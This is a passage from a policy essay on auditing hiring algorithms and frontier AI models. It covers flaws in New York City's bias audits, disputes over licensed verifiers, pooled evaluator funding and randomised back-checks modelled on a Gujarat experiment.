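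The law still leaves auditors with difficult decisions. They judge whether there is enough real data for a statistically significant audit. If there isn't, they can use test data, for which the department sets no requirements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

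The results are poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, conducted by 11 auditors. Some had plain errors, such as a selection rate that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. Others used random numbers as test data in place of applicants' scores. Such an audit will tend to find no bias even if the real tool is biased, because random numbers don't depend on an applicant's group.

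Missing data caused more trouble, because in 83 per cent of the audits some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Suppose a tool shortlists 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 20 in 150 and the ratio 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues made that extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent. A competent auditor would at least have calculated and reported this range.

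A good practical exam could screen out people who make mistakes of this kind, so the New York case supports certification. Other faults have little to do with skill. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An exam for auditors wouldn't change the city's rule that lets employers rely on audits pooling several companies' data. Under that rule, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

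Many audits are never published. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), that found 14 audit reports. Most of them showed no breach of the four-fifths rule, although other research suggested that many tools do breach it. The researchers suspected that employers published good results and withheld bad ones, because a published audit showing discrimination could help someone sue. *Null Compliance* adds that the audits measure only one kind of bias, for race and gender. With the unfavourable reports missing, outsiders can't use the published ones to work out which auditors find the most faults.

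The city also failed to check the auditors reliably, which suggests that whoever checks auditors needs some competence too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints, yet 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the department.

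The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained the staff to improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The hiring-tool law remains in force, and the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. That study does not have to cover auditors, but the new division could start testing them by recalculating the figures in a sample of published audits, which requires only the applicant data and a spreadsheet.

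### The dispute over a market of verifiers

In New York, employers can choose a lenient auditor. People who want outside checks on frontier models disagree about whether licensing would stop developers from doing the same. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that independent verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Under Fathom's licensing model, developers that opt in would also choose their verifier. Competition is supposed to push verifiers to develop better tests, and a verifier that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence.

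Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that verifiers would instead compete on speed and price, and do no more than the government's minimum. Like Zeltser on AIUC, Scholl compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before 2008. If an agency refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank selling the package immediately took its business to another agency. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings took years to arrive and never threatened their survival.

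If leniency brings a verifier an extra 10 a year in fees and losing its licence would cost it 100, leniency is profitable unless the verifier thinks it has at least a 10 per cent chance of losing the licence each year. Scholl doubts that regulators would make the threat to revoke a licence credible, because governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few in the market. Frontier verifiers are scarcer than accountants, so governments seem likely to be just as reluctant to revoke their licences.

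Scholl adds that customers may not push for strict verification. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI may prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. This is worse than the lemons market, where buyers wanted quality but couldn't recognise it.

People discussed random assignment as part of the remedy for the rating agencies. But Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that Fathom expects to improve the tests, since no verifier could win customers by being better. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because auditors there couldn't win customers either but earned more for accuracy. A scheme could assign verifiers at random and give a bonus or more work to those who find more faults. Checking their accuracy would be harder than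 in Gujarat, where technicians could measure the smoke again, because nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's dangerous behaviours. A bonus could therefore initially cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers.

Scholl argues persuasively against a market in which developers pick their verifiers and no one repeats the verifiers' work. The argument is less persuasive against licensing itself, because Gujarat's reformed system still relied on certified private auditors. Fathom's proposal would be much stronger if developers did not choose their verifiers.

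### Pooled funding and the fear of losing access

Frontier evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, an October 2026 report, quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators say privately: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR's Rif Saurous had described the same pressure to the state Senate. An evaluator in that position may leave out a doubtful finding or choose a gentler word without ever writing anything false.

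Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, so that no developer pays its own evaluator. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. If ten developers paid into a fund that hired their evaluators, a developer that disliked a report could not punish its evaluator by cancelling the next contract.

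Pooled funding would not stop that developer from refusing the evaluator access to its next model. In Gujarat the plant had to use the auditor it was assigned, and pooled funding for AI needs an equivalent rule. Someone other than the contributors also needs to run the pool. If developers can reduce their payments after a bad year, evaluators will still have a reason to please them, though a weaker one, because each evaluator depends on the whole group.

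In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators called on developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If several groups evaluate a system, a group that omits a finding risks having another group publish it. This works only if the groups can publish and don't all fear the same developer.

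A law could force developers to give evaluators access. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Voluntary access might bring better cooperation, but it lets the developer exclude a critic. For models that could cause serious harm, it seems better to have an evaluator the developer can't dismiss, even if the developer cooperates grudgingly.

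### Checks to put beside a certificate

The most useful addition is a back-check, a second audit of the same system by someone the auditee didn't choose. Not every audit needs one. If one in five audits is back-checked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who falsified 15 reports would have about a 96 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked, but one who falsified three would have only a 49 per cent chance. A frontier evaluator who does five audits a year would have none of them back-checked in about one year in three, so a regulator should repeat the main tests in all or nearly all frontier audits.

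If repeating an audit costs as much as the original, back-checking one in five raises total spending by a fifth. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for small developers would leave gaps in the market. A levy for back-checks should therefore rise with the size of the auditee. A cheaper check is to plant a few faults in the material that auditors receive. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind, in which the person paying the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it.

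The reports also have to be public. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would keep them on one public site in a standard, machine-readable format. They also want old versions preserved, because they found employers and auditors replacing one year's audit with the next at the same web address. California's register lists auditors but does not require them to publish their findings, so outsiders can't use it to compare audits. Publication requirements also have to be enforced. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but that does little to deter a company that expects nobody to check.

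Rotating auditors is easy and worth doing, but Gujarat's three-year limit achieved little on its own. Reported violations fell by only about 4 per cent when an auditor returned to a factory, and a newcomer to a complicated AI system may need weeks to learn what the last auditor knew. A scheme could replace one member of the team each year.

Back-checks would also help fill the gap in the evidence about certification. If a regulator repeated a random fifth of all audits by certified and uncertified auditors, it could count the real faults each group missed and the false ones each reported. To limit selection effects, it could assign both groups to clients at random and test all the auditors before any of them trained for certification. It could then send each certificate holder's results to the certification body. These results would be a better basis for renewal than study hours.
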